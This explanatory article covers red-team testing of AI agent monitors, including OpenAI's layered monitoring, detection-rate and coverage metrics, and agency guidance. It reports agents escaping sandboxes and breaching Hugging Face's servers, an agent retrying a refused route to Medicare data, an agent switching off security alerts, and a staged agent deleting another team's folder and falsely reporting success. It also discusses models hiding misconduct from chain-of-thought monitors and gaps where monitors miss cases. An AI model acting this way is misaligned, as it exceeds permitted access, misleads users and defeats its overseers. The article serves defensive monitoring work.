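# Continuous red-team testing of AI agent monitoring and its limits

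## What agent monitoring is and why it has to be tested with staged misbehaviour

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs commands in a shell, opens web pages or edits a code repository, then reads the result and chooses its next step, sometimes continuing for hours. Companies that run agents keep a transcript of each run, containing the instructions, the tool calls, the results and, where the developer can see it, the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads this activity and flags whatever looks harmful or unauthorised.

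Monitors make mistakes, and a company that relies on one needs to know how many. Companies usually check by staging misbehaviour, feeding it to the monitor and counting what it catches. The people or models that produce the staged misbehaviour are the red team, and each staged example is a planted case. Testing is continuous when the company repeats it as its agents and monitors change.

Monitors need to watch how an agent does its work, because checking the finished result is not enough. The Indian Express article *When AI agents slip the leash* describes an OpenAI agent that was collecting public data on medical spending and ended up with access to the Australian Medicare website. When it was refused access by one route, it tried another. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told the newspaper that a second attempt after a refusal should have been a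 red flag. Someone reading only the finished summary might have noticed nothing wrong.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a post from the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that AI developers run internally. It adds that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

### OpenAI's layered system

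OpenAI's monitoring is a useful example because it has most of the parts such a system can have. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four numbered layers, backed by human responders. The early layers use few resources and cover a lot of activity. The later ones use more and work mainly on what the early ones pass on to them.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. A probe is a small classifier that flags worrying patterns in a language model's activations, the large arrays of numbers the model computes internally as it runs. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds little computation. OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts more false alarms as a result, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking*. The company also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the next layer, because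 it is still working out whether the probes catch unfamiliar misbehaviour. Frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1.

Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation, and passes suspicious cases to Layer 2. For the training runs and Codex traffic, this check happens at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up room in its context window, the text a model can take in at once. A single turn can last a long time, which is presumably why OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

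At Layer 2, an investigating agent tries to establish what happened in a flagged case. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, look up the purpose of the evaluation that agent was taking, and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. There are two kinds of investigator. The security investigator looks for events that may need someone to step in, such as an agent escaping its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it). The alignment investigator collects behaviour worth studying, even if it isn't urgent.

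For sensitive workloads, Layer 3 then compares the transcript with outside evidence from network logs, system telemetry and records of earlier incidents to determine whether to alert a person. If a workload has no Layer 3, the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert people directly.

When paging is switched on, high-priority security alerts typically reach members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes, NDTV Profit reports. The responders review the evidence and contain the problem, and some critical alerts pause the workload automatically. For outside customers, the system does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers, though in some settings it can pause a conversation and show the user why.

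All of this is OpenAI's description of its own system. It describes the system's parts, but readers can't tell from it how much misbehaviour gets past them.

### Why the logs cannot show what the monitor missed

Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts in a month and the monitor flags 2,000 of them. Staff read all 2,000 and find that 50 show real misbehaviour and 1,950 are false alarms.

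The company now has a decent estimate of its false alarm rate, the share of harmless activity that the monitor flags: 1,950 out of roughly a million, or about 0.2%. The detection rate, also called recall, is another matter:

detection rate = misbehaviour flagged ÷ (misbehaviour flagged + misbehaviour missed)

The company knows about the 50 cases the monitor caught, but not how many it missed among the 998,000 transcripts that nobody has labelled. The detection rate is 100% if the monitor missed none, 50% if it missed 50, and 10% if it missed 450. The monitor's output is identical in all three situations, and the false alarm rate stays at 0.195%.

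People cannot realistically read the other 998,000 transcripts from the month. At five minutes each, that would take one person about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of work. The reader would also have to recognise things that the monitor missed.

Trends have the same problem. If the number of confirmed flags halves between spring and autumn, the agents may be behaving better or the monitor may be getting worse, and the flags alone cannot show which. OpenAI acknowledges this general problem in its own data. Its December 2026 post *How we measure alignment* says that "Monitors may miss misbehavior" and that measurements from internal use depend on the work the models happen to encounter and the failures the monitors can detect.

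Planted cases let engineers measure how often a monitor misses misbehaviour, because whoever made each case knows the right answer. If the monitor flags 166 of 200 planted cases, its detection rate on those cases is 83%, and engineers can examine all 34 misses. The test also needs benign lookalikes, which are harmless transcripts that resemble the planted cases, because otherwise a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

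Recorded incidents can be used to test monitors in a similar way, since investigators have already worked out what the agents did. OpenAI's October post lists three ways of evaluating the monitors: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. The audits differ from the other two because they examine real traffic, where nobody knows beforehand what the agents did.

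The 83% was measured on those 200 cases, and it applies to real misbehaviour only as far as real misbehaviour resembles them. Someone also had to decide what the right answers were. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," Arora told The Indian Express, and he expects many organisations to roll out agents without writing down what the agent may and may not do. This is as much a problem for the test as for the monitor. If there is no rule on whether an agent may try a second route after a refusal, nobody can mark the monitor right or wrong for not flagging it.

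### Three places to lose a case

A detection rate covers one step out of three, and a company can do well on it while catching very little.

*Scope coverage* is the share of agent activity that reaches the monitor. A house with a smoke alarm in the kitchen but none in the garage has incomplete scope coverage, however good the alarm is.

*Detection rate* is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags, out of all the misbehaviour that reaches it. A shop guard who sees every customer leave and stops six out of ten shoplifters has a detection rate of 60%.

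*Response coverage* is the share of correct flags that somebody acts on in time. It falls when people get used to alerts and start ignoring them.

Multiplying the three shares gives the proportion of misbehaviour the company acts on in time only if misbehaviour is spread evenly across all activity and responders treat every correct flag alike. Under those assumptions, 90% scope coverage, an 80% detection rate and 75% response coverage would give 54%. There is no reason to expect an even spread. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's servers. The incident began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors, as Diario TI notes, so a high detection rate elsewhere would not have helped at that point.

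OpenAI has since widened the scope of its monitoring. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors now cover all internal Codex traffic. They also cover all evaluations and reinforcement learning for models that match or beat GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship of September 2026. For the wider group of models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking, they cover "most" workloads, leaving an unstated share unmonitored.

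monika_j and Hobbhahn keep scope and detection apart in their proposal for embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims. Their first claim is that monitors run in all internal deployment contexts. Their second is that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, roughly an AI system operating inside the company beyond its control. The separation is worth having because the two claims need different evidence. A company can support the first with a good inventory of where its agents run, but no inventory will support the second.

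### Tested kinds, new forms and unknown risks

A red team can only stage misbehaviour that someone has thought of. A test suite's catalogue is the written list of the kinds of misbehaviour the suite is meant to represent. A risk can relate to this catalogue in three ways.

*Tested kinds* are in the catalogue and have matching planted cases. OpenAI says its evaluations of GPT-6.2 cover getting round restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, taking destructive actions or actions beyond the agent's permissions, carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents, and breaking the company's written principles for model behaviour. Those evaluations test models rather than monitors, but a monitor's catalogue would include many of the same failures.

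*New forms of known kinds* of misbehaviour are on the list in general terms, but no planted case looks quite like them. For example, an agent can escape from a sealed environment to the internet by many routes. In July the agents got out through a flaw in a server for software packages. In September a model in a training run got out through DNS queries, the lookups that turn web names into addresses. OpenAI says its monitors flagged the September escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That is encouraging, but it is one case, and OpenAI could not have reported an escape that nobody noticed.

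*Unknown risks* are kinds of misbehaviour that are not in the catalogue because nobody has thought of them. No current example is possible, since writing one down would add it to the catalogue, but a past surprise can illustrate the idea. OpenAI disclosed that an agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages, which it took to include the monitoring notifications. Anybody's catalogue would include "agent disables oversight", but probably not "agent disables oversight by following an unrelated instruction too literally". Whether this counts as an unknown risk or a new form of a known one depends on how broadly the catalogue is worded, so a company can reduce its unknown risks on paper by writing vaguer headings.

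A test suite gives direct evidence of how well monitoring detects the kinds of misbehaviour in the suite. It gives partial evidence about new forms of known kinds, and this evidence is stronger the more closely the new form resembles the planted cases. The suite contains no examples of unknown risks, and it is hard to tell whether its results support any conclusions about them.

It is hard to dispute that real use will produce situations no test author wrote. OpenAI went further on its alignment research blog, saying that "unknown unknowns" arise only once models meet the full range of real-world use. Taken strictly, that would mean nobody could find one before release. This claim looks too strong, because the company's December post describes AI auditors that search for new failures in environments they can alter and that have already exposed gaps in its set of evaluations.

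### What "continuous" adds

A round of testing measures how well one monitor works on the behaviour of one model doing one range of work, and all three soon change.

An agent monitoring system can change substantially within months. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI's system for its internal coding agents used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review sessions after they had ended and passed suspicious cases to people. Seven months later, the company described four layers of monitoring, with checks at the end of every turn, so a detection rate from March would describe a different system.

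A new model can change the detection rate even if the monitor stays the same. The rate depends partly on the model's monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves this out, so a company that replaces the first model with the second weakens its monitoring. OpenAI has therefore committed to reporting monitorability results in the system cards (the safety documents published with a release) of its future frontier reasoning models for as long as it relies on reading their reasoning.

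The same November post uses the phrase "continuously red-team" for a different exercise, in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes and reach the live internet. That exercise tests whether an agent can get out. A company could pass it even if its monitor would not have noticed the attempt.

The work agents do also varies between settings and changes over time. OpenAI warned in its December post that internal use reflects the habits of its researchers, so findings from it may not hold elsewhere. Arora describes a more gradual change, in which an agent gains access to more and more tools and nobody checks whether it still needs all of them for its original task. The planted cases and their expected answers then need to be reviewed. Reading a customer database may be a clear violation when the red team writes the case and part of the agent's job six months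 later.

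## How a continuous test suite is built, run and scored against a list of known risks

The catalogue comes first, and the rest of the work is a loop that starts from it:

```
write the catalogue: kinds of misbehaviour, each with a rule and a severity

for each entry in the catalogue:
    write several scenarios
    for each scenario:
        make a planted case        (right answer: flag)
        make a benign lookalike    (right answer: do not flag)

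on a schedule, and after any change of model, tool, prompt,
permission or monitor:
    give every transcript to the monitor
    work out the detection rate for each catalogue entry
    work out the false alarm rate on the lookalikes
    compare both with the previous run
    for each wrong answer:
        find the cause
        repair the monitor, the transcript or the rule
        keep the case as a regression test
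    run the whole suite again
```

In software engineering, a regression test is a test that a team keeps in its suite after fixing a fault, to catch the fault if it comes back.

### From a catalogue entry to a pair of transcripts

An entry such as "the agent exceeds its permissions" needs a rule about what the agent may do. One way to write such entries is to start from what the agent can do. Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, propose going through an agent's tools and matching each one to the risks it brings, using the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists more than 1,600 risks.

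AGENTSAFE gives the example of a hospital's diagnostic agent. The agent can read patient records, so the register gets a row for leaking identifiable data in a summary. It also connects to insurance systems, so another row covers an outsider who manipulates the agent's tool calls to misreport whether a patient is eligible. AGENTSAFE is a proposal rather than an experiment, but its procedure lets someone see which rows to add when the agent gets a new tool.

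Each row then needs scenarios. In *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming*, AWS recommends documenting each scenario with a description, the detection mechanism that should respond and the criteria for success. The mechanism is easy to leave out. Suppose a model that reviews transcripts should notice a destructive command but misses it, and the alert comes from a simple rule that happened to match a file name. If the scenario doesn't specify which mechanism should respond, the suite would record a catch even though the reviewing model missed the command.

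In one scenario for the entry "destructive action beyond the agent's permissions", a coding agent has to free up disk space on a test server, and its instructions cover one folder. It finds a second, larger folder that belongs to another team, deletes both, and tells the user the clean-up went well. The red team produces a transcript of this and labels it "flag".

The benign lookalike uses the same server, folders and commands, but its instructions mention that the other team has agreed to the deletion, so the monitor should not flag it. A monitor that flags every large deletion will get the planted case right and the lookalike wrong. To get both right, it has to compare what the agent did with what the agent was allowed to do. In a second lookalike, the agent could open the other team's folder, identify its owner and leave it alone.

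The red team then writes several more scenarios for the same entry, varying the task, the tools, the length of the run and how openly the agent writes about what it is doing. It also helps to have a second person label the transcripts without seeing the first person's labels. Where the two disagree, the rule is usually too vague, and finding this out before testing the monitor saves work.

### Running the suite and reading the misses

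The monitor should receive each transcript the way it receives real activity, with the same context and without the label. If it normally checks an agent at the end of each turn, the test has to feed it the transcript turn by turn. Otherwise the monitor can use later turns to judge earlier ones. Feeding the turns in order also lets engineers record how long the monitor took to raise an alert, which matters as much as the alert itself if the agent is deleting things.

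An AI monitor can give different answers to the same transcript, a problem that conventional software tests mostly avoid. A company might therefore run each case five times. If the monitor flags the deleted folder in three of the five runs, the fair score for that case is 60%. Counting the case as caught because at least one run flagged it would overstate the monitor's performance, since the monitor may run only once in real use.

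Someone then has to read the misses to find their causes. In the deleted-folder example, the monitor may never have received the part of the transcript with the deletion, in which case engineers need to repair the connection because a better prompt won't help. It may have received the whole transcript but no information about which folder the agent was allowed to touch, in which case it needs more context. It may have given the deletion a suspicion score just below the threshold for an alert. Or the test may be wrong to count this as a miss, because the instructions could fairly be read as covering both folders.

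Adding a line to the monitor's instructions about deleting other teams' folders fixes this case, but possibly no others. Engineers can check by running the other scenarios for the same entry on the risk list, and they also need to run the harmless lookalikes. Suppose the new instructions raise the number of planted cases caught from 12 of 20 to 17, but also raise the number of lookalikes flagged from 1 of 20 to 9. The monitor now flags more of both but is hardly better at telling them apart.

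The lookalikes are mainly useful for comparing one version of the monitor with the next. The 9 in 20 is not the false alarm rate in everyday use, because the red team chose lookalikes that are hard to tell apart from misbehaviour, and most harmless activity looks nothing like it.

Engineers also have to decide whether to use the results to train the agent. Diario TI reports that when a training sample triggers one of OpenAI's monitors, the company keeps the sample in training and leaves its reward unchanged. OpenAI argues that a model that receives less reward when its chain of thought reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping, and it cites earlier work in which it observed this effect. If that happened, the monitor's results on old planted cases could stay the same while misconduct in new activity became harder to detect.

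Once the repair works, the missed case stays in the suite as a regression test. OpenAI does the same when testing its models. When it identifies a failure, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around that failure and tracks the results across model generations.

The results should list regression tests separately. Suppose a monitor misses 36 of 200 planted cases, and engineers repair it until it catches all 200. The perfect score shows that the known faults have stayed fixed, but it doesn't establish a 100% detection rate, because the engineers tuned the monitor on the cases it had missed. Estimating that rate again requires new planted cases from people who did not tune the monitor.

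### When to run it again

AWS recommends automated security tests on every deployment and on a schedule, along with regular exercises led by people. It warns against mistakes such as testing only at launch and failing to fix the problems found. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests starting with a test every quarter for high-risk agents and every six months for the rest. It also recommends testing after a significant change, such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection. Each round should include the original scenarios and any new ones.

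Microsoft's tests ask whether an agent resists an attack, so they are not monitor tests, though the timetable carries over. A quarter seems long for a company whose monitoring changes as fast as OpenAI's did in 2026. It also seems unnecessary, because a monitor can read stored transcripts at any hour without anybody setting up an agent. (AWS and Microsoft both sell tools for this kind of testing, so neither is a neutral judge of how much of it a customer needs.)

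How much work a new run takes depends on what changed:

- If engineers change only the monitor, such as its prompt or threshold, they can run every stored transcript through the new version.
- If the agent gets a new model, the stored transcripts show how the old model behaved. The red team has to run the scenarios again with the new one.
- A new tool needs new scenarios and perhaps a new catalogue entry.
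- After a change of permissions, the red team has to check the labels. If the coding agent now has authority over both folders, its old planted case becomes a lookalike.

AWS also advises companies to keep scenarios and results in versioned storage. Versioning matters because the score depends on which cases are in the suite. If the detection rate falls from 82% to 76% after the red team adds 40 difficult cases, the monitor may not have changed. To compare two monitors, engineers have to run both on the same version of the suite.

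### Recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts

According to Diario TI, OpenAI evaluates its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. The ratings in this table are rough judgements about these kinds of material in general, and OpenAI has not endorsed them.

| Material | Realism | Cost | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | High, since an agent really did it | Low to replay, once investigators have worked out what happened | Low, limited to what has happened and somebody noticed |
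| Simulated attacks | Medium to high, with real tools in a staged situation | High, because someone has to build the environment and run the attack | Medium, limited by the red team's time and ideas |
| Synthetic transcripts | Lowest, since a model makes up some or all of the record | Low per transcript, plus the cost of checking them | High, within the catalogue its authors work from |

The best-known recorded incident is the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. OpenAI ran the recorded activity through its new monitors, which is called a replay test. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the original incident.

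The replay result is good but expected, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to that incident and its engineers knew what the agents had done. The replay is therefore a regression test. It gives good reason to think the new system would catch the same events, but much less reason to expect it to catch different ones. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and Diario TI found no published independent validation.

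There are also few incidents to replay. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, according to a security executive writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He counts more than 80 himself. Even 80 incidents would make a small suite if they had to represent ten or more kinds of misbehaviour, and the four companies presumably do not have one another's transcripts.

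Staff reports are another source of recorded cases. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 that its earlier monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through internal channels, along with others they had not reported. Missing the reported cases would have shown a serious weakness, but catching them is weaker evidence that a monitor works, because employees report what they can see, and misbehaviour that a person notices in passing is probably easier for a monitor to detect too.

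Simulated attacks can produce events that have not happened yet. The red team builds an environment with tools and files, then has a person or a model carry out the misbehaviour there. This takes work, but the commands actually run and the results come from real software. The staged events also enter the company's records. In the same March disclosure, about 1,000 conversations had set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal red-teaming. Unless engineers mark such cases clearly, an increase in red-teaming can be mistaken for an increase in real misbehaviour by the agents.

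A language model can write a synthetic transcript, including the instructions, tool calls and results, without any agent having to run. It can write a hundred versions within hours, but the transcripts may contradict themselves. For example, a file might be empty at one step and contain 300 lines at the next, though nobody has changed it. The monitor may then flag the transcript for the inconsistency, and the engineers will wrongly credit it with spotting misbehaviour. Transcripts written by one model can also resemble one another more than those from real runs would.

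Some useful test cases mix real and staged material. To compare its models, OpenAI has them continue from recorded sessions while another language model simulates the tool responses, using a snapshot of the code repository and the recorded calls. A red team could similarly take a real session up to a certain point and stage misbehaviour after it. This keeps much of the untidiness of real work, although OpenAI acknowledges that simulated tool responses can still reveal that the session isn't real.

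Because the materials differ this much, each needs its own score. In a suite with 20 recorded incidents and 980 synthetic transcripts, a monitor could miss all 20 incidents and ten of the synthetic transcripts and still have an overall detection rate of 97%.

OpenAI reported that monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases in its tests than monitors using two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. It acknowledged that part of the advantage came from a monitoring prompt its engineers had optimised for Sol. A fairer comparison would have used a prompt tuned to each model.

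A suite is best suited to comparisons like this, because all three models are tested on the same cases and any fault in the cases affects all three. But Diario TI points out that OpenAI's text gives no numerical detection rates. "Significantly more" could describe 95% against 88% or 60% against 35%, and an outsider would draw very different conclusions from the two.

### Testing the sandbox is a separate job

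In August 2026, OpenAI listed "continuous security testing" among its new requirements for research environments, along with stronger isolation and tighter network controls. This testing, like the sandbox red-teaming in OpenAI's November post, concerns containment rather than detection, so it does not belong in the loop above.

Still, a company that runs sandbox exercises could also use them to test the monitor at little extra cost. Every attempted escape leaves a transcript, and the red team already knows the right label for it, so the company could add these transcripts to the suite as simulated attacks.

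### Counting coverage, and what a tick is worth

Companies can usually adapt lists published by security organisations instead of writing a catalogue from nothing. MITRE ATT&CK, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes how real attackers behave on computer networks. It is a table in which each column is a goal, such as stealing credentials, and the cells below it are techniques for reaching that goal. MITRE ATLAS is a similar resource for attacks on AI systems. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a list of ten risks for agentic applications, which AWS suggests using as the main basis for a scenario library.

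To count coverage, a team goes through the chosen list and ticks every entry for which it has at least one test:

coverage = entries with at least one test ÷ all entries in the list

A team with tests for eight of OWASP's ten entries has 80% coverage. Calculating coverage is useful mainly because it shows which two entries have no tests. It doesn't measure protection, though a manager or customer may read it that way. An entry counts as covered whether it has one planted case or 500, even if the monitor misses all of them. In some companies, an entry counts as covered if a detection rule merely exists, whether or not anybody has tried it.

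Security products had this problem before AI agents did. Endpoint products watch laptops and servers for signs of an attack, and their makers label each detection rule with the ATT&CK technique it addresses. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Apurva Virkud and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) compares the rules from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, all commercial providers, with Sigma, a crowdsourced set.

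Each of the four covered roughly half of ATT&CK's techniques. Many of the uncovered techniques could not realistically be turned into detection rules. For example, an attacker who reads about a company's staff on public websites leaves no trace on the company's laptops. An endpoint product therefore could not cover every technique, and there would have been some reason to doubt a vendor that claimed full coverage.

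Virkud and colleagues then took 37 specific threats that at least two of the products had rules for, and checked whether the products gave them the same ATT&CK labels. The products fully agreed less than 3% of the time, and about half the time they had no label in common. Two products can therefore cover the same ATT&CK label while catching different attacks, or catch the same attack under different labels.

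The study looked at labels on rules rather than planted cases, but a red team also has to decide how to label its cases. The agent that deleted another team's folder took a destructive action, exceeded its permissions and misled the user about what it had done. The red team could file the transcript under one of these risks or all three. If it chose all three, one case would count as coverage of three risks on the list.

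Programmers have an older version of the question, about code coverage, which is the share of a program's code that its tests run. Many teams set a target for it. Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes tested whether higher coverage means better tests in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2014. They generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. Then, much as a red team plants misbehaviour for a monitor to catch, they planted small artificial bugs in the programs and counted how many each suite caught.

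Suites with higher coverage caught more bugs, but they also tended to contain more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and bugs caught was only low to moderate. Stricter definitions of coverage did not strengthen it much. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding the parts of a program that need more tests but is a poor target.

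Artificial bugs in Java programs are only a loose analogy for misbehaving agents, and the comparison probably makes the catalogue look better than it is. Programmers can count every line of their program, so 70% coverage is a share of a known total, whereas nobody knows how many risks a complete catalogue would contain.

The choice of list also affects which failures the suite tests. AWS describes the OWASP list as covering prompt injection, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and hijacking of the agent's behaviour. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. A team could cover most of the list with attacks like this and still have very few tests in which the agent goes wrong without outside influence, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their sandbox in the July breach.

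### One test run, three headline figures

An example with invented figures shows the gap between coverage and detection. A company's catalogue has ten entries for an internal coding agent. The company has 20 planted cases for each entry and rates each entry's severity from 1 to 10.

| Catalogue entry | Severity | Caught, of 20 | Detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims to have run tests that it skipped | 1 | 20 | 100% |
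| Installs an unapproved package in its own workspace | 1 | 20 | 100% |
| Hides an obstacle from the user | 1 | 19 | 95% |
| Removes a validation check | 2 | 19 | 95% |
| Reads files unrelated to its task | 2 | 18 | 90% |
| Tries another route after a refusal | 3 | 18 | 90% |
| Deletes another team's data | 5 | 17 | 85% |
| Uses somebody else's credentials | 5 | 15 | 75% |
| Sends confidential data outside the company | 10 | 10 | 50% |
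| Leaves its sandbox | 10 | 8 | 40% |

All ten entries have tests, so the company can report 100% coverage. The average of the ten detection rates is 82%. To weight that average by severity, multiply each rate by its severity, add up the results and divide by the total severity:

weighted detection rate = sum of (severity × detection rate) ÷ sum of severities = 26.35 ÷ 40 = 66%

So the same monitor scores 100%, 82% or 66% on the same day, and all three figures are correct. A reader who saw only the 100% would not know that the monitor had missed 12 of the 20 sandbox escapes.

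The choice of figure also affects what the engineers fix next. Suppose they have time to fix two misses. They could fix the last one in "hides an obstacle" and the last one in "removes a validation check", which are probably easy, or they could catch two more sandbox escapes. Either choice raises the plain average from 82% to 83%, but the first raises the weighted figure by less than half a point, while the second raises it by two and a half points.

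Averaging the catch rates of the entries does at least keep extra easy cases from inflating the score. If the red team writes another 50 easy cases for each of the top two entries and the monitor catches them all, the total goes from 164 catches in 200 cases (82%) to 264 in 300 (88%), even though the monitor is no better. The average of the ten entries' rates stays at 82%.

Severity weights are subjective, and the weighted score depends on them. It would be 73% if the two worst entries had a severity of 5 instead of 10, and 59% if they had a severity of 20. The weights also leave out how often each kind of misbehaviour happens, which the company may not know. A weighted score is therefore reasonable for tracking one monitor over time with fixed weights, but unreliable for comparing two companies that chose their own.

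This is also a reason to be careful with the single "Risk Coverage Score" that Khan and colleagues propose, which would combine signals such as how quickly a safeguard detects a problem, whether it contains the problem and how much harm remains. They also suggest separate measures for particular risks, including recall for data theft, and those would be more useful to an engineer. A report with room for only one thing should include the table.

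### What the official guidance asks for

In March 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a report on monitoring AI systems after release, based on three workshops and a literature review. NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods. In May, the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI agents. They asked organisations to introduce agents in stages and assess them continuously against changing threats (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*).

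On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the guidance closest to this subject, ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while companies train and evaluate highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because an executive order requires it.

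The practices centre on the "SI control incident", an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures that keep them within their task or under human oversight. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses make good planted cases because they are real and the company obtained them without suffering the damage of an incident.

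The agencies advise operators to red-team their monitors with both people and AI systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Several of the other practices fit into the test loop:

- Operators should define the security boundaries and the permitted actions of each agent, which gives the red team a rule to mark against.
- They should bring in independent auditors to assess their monitoring and detection.
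- After an incident, they should confirm that monitors and logs work before they restart the agents. In effect this is one more occasion to run the suite.

The agencies recommend testing control measures with AI systems only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. This warning also matters to anyone producing simulated attacks, because an AI red team is itself an agent assigned to misbehave.

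The recommendation to red-team monitors, as The Vanguard USA reports it, sets no number of cases and no pass mark. A company could follow it with ten planted cases or ten thousand, and could meet it with the monitor in the table above. The practices are voluntary, so a company could also ignore them.

The definition of an incident also affects the catalogue. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. Actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor therefore count as instructed, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out. Much of the OWASP list concerns such attacks. A company that builds its suite from only one of these documents will miss much of what the other covers, so it needs both, with each case labelled to show whether the agent was attacked or went wrong by itself.

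The executive in TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the definition for this reason. He also objects that the practices list four places to monitor (the model, the software harness around it, the host machine and the network) but omit the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. His role at a security company gives him an interest in the answer. Test designers can still easily act on his point by specifying, for each scenario, the log in which the misbehaviour would appear. If the monitor does not read that log, engineers will know before they run the test why it will miss the misbehaviour.

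## Testing every link from the log to the human response

A monitor can score well on stored transcripts even if nobody has connected it to the agents it is meant to watch. A company's chance of catching misbehaviour in time also depends on what happens before and after the monitor does its work:

```
chance of catching misbehaviour in time

  =  chance that it reaches the monitor            (scope coverage)

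  ×  chance that the monitor flags it,
     given that it reached the monitor             (detection rate)

  ×  chance that somebody acts on it in time,
     given that the monitor flagged it             (response coverage)
```

The multiplication is exact because each chance is conditional on the step before it. But companies rarely know how much of their agents' misbehaviour reaches the monitor, so they use the share of all agent activity that reaches it as a stand-in. A drill that uses only blatant cases can also overstate response coverage, because responders may act on every blatant case but dismiss half of the subtle ones.

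A piece of misbehaviour has to get through all of these steps before a company has dealt with it:

```
agent acts
  → log records it
  → log reaches the monitor
  → monitor flags it
  → alert reaches a person
  → person recognises the problem
  → person stops the agent
```

In an offline suite, engineers run the monitor on stored transcripts and read its verdicts. The test leaves out how logs reach the monitor and what happens after a flag, so it measures only the detection rate. The score would stay the same if a configuration change cut off the logs from half the company's agents, or if every alert went to the inbox of an engineer who had left the company.

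### The July 2026 incident as a failure of scope

The Hugging Face incident began in ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well OpenAI's models could exploit vulnerable software. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' full capabilities, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which draws on Reuters. Because the misalignment monitors were off, scope coverage for this workload was zero, and those monitors could not have caught anything, whatever their detection rate.

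The detection rate may have been adequate. The technical report argues that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its public products would have classified the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement, made afterwards, but if it is right, engineers could have spent the first half of 2026 improving the monitor without changing the outcome in July.

Testers have good reason to switch off some safeguards in a capability test, because a model that refuses to attack anything will look weaker than it is. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads the transcript and alerts a person, because the monitor doesn't affect the agent's score.

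The timeline shows how long an incident can last when nobody is monitoring it. According to The Decoder, the agents first tried to leave the test environment as early as 9 July, and the breach of Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how Hugging Face reported the breach to the police before knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI employees found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, at least nine days after the first attempts. The logs had therefore recorded at least part of the activity, but they had not been passed to anyone or anything that would read them.

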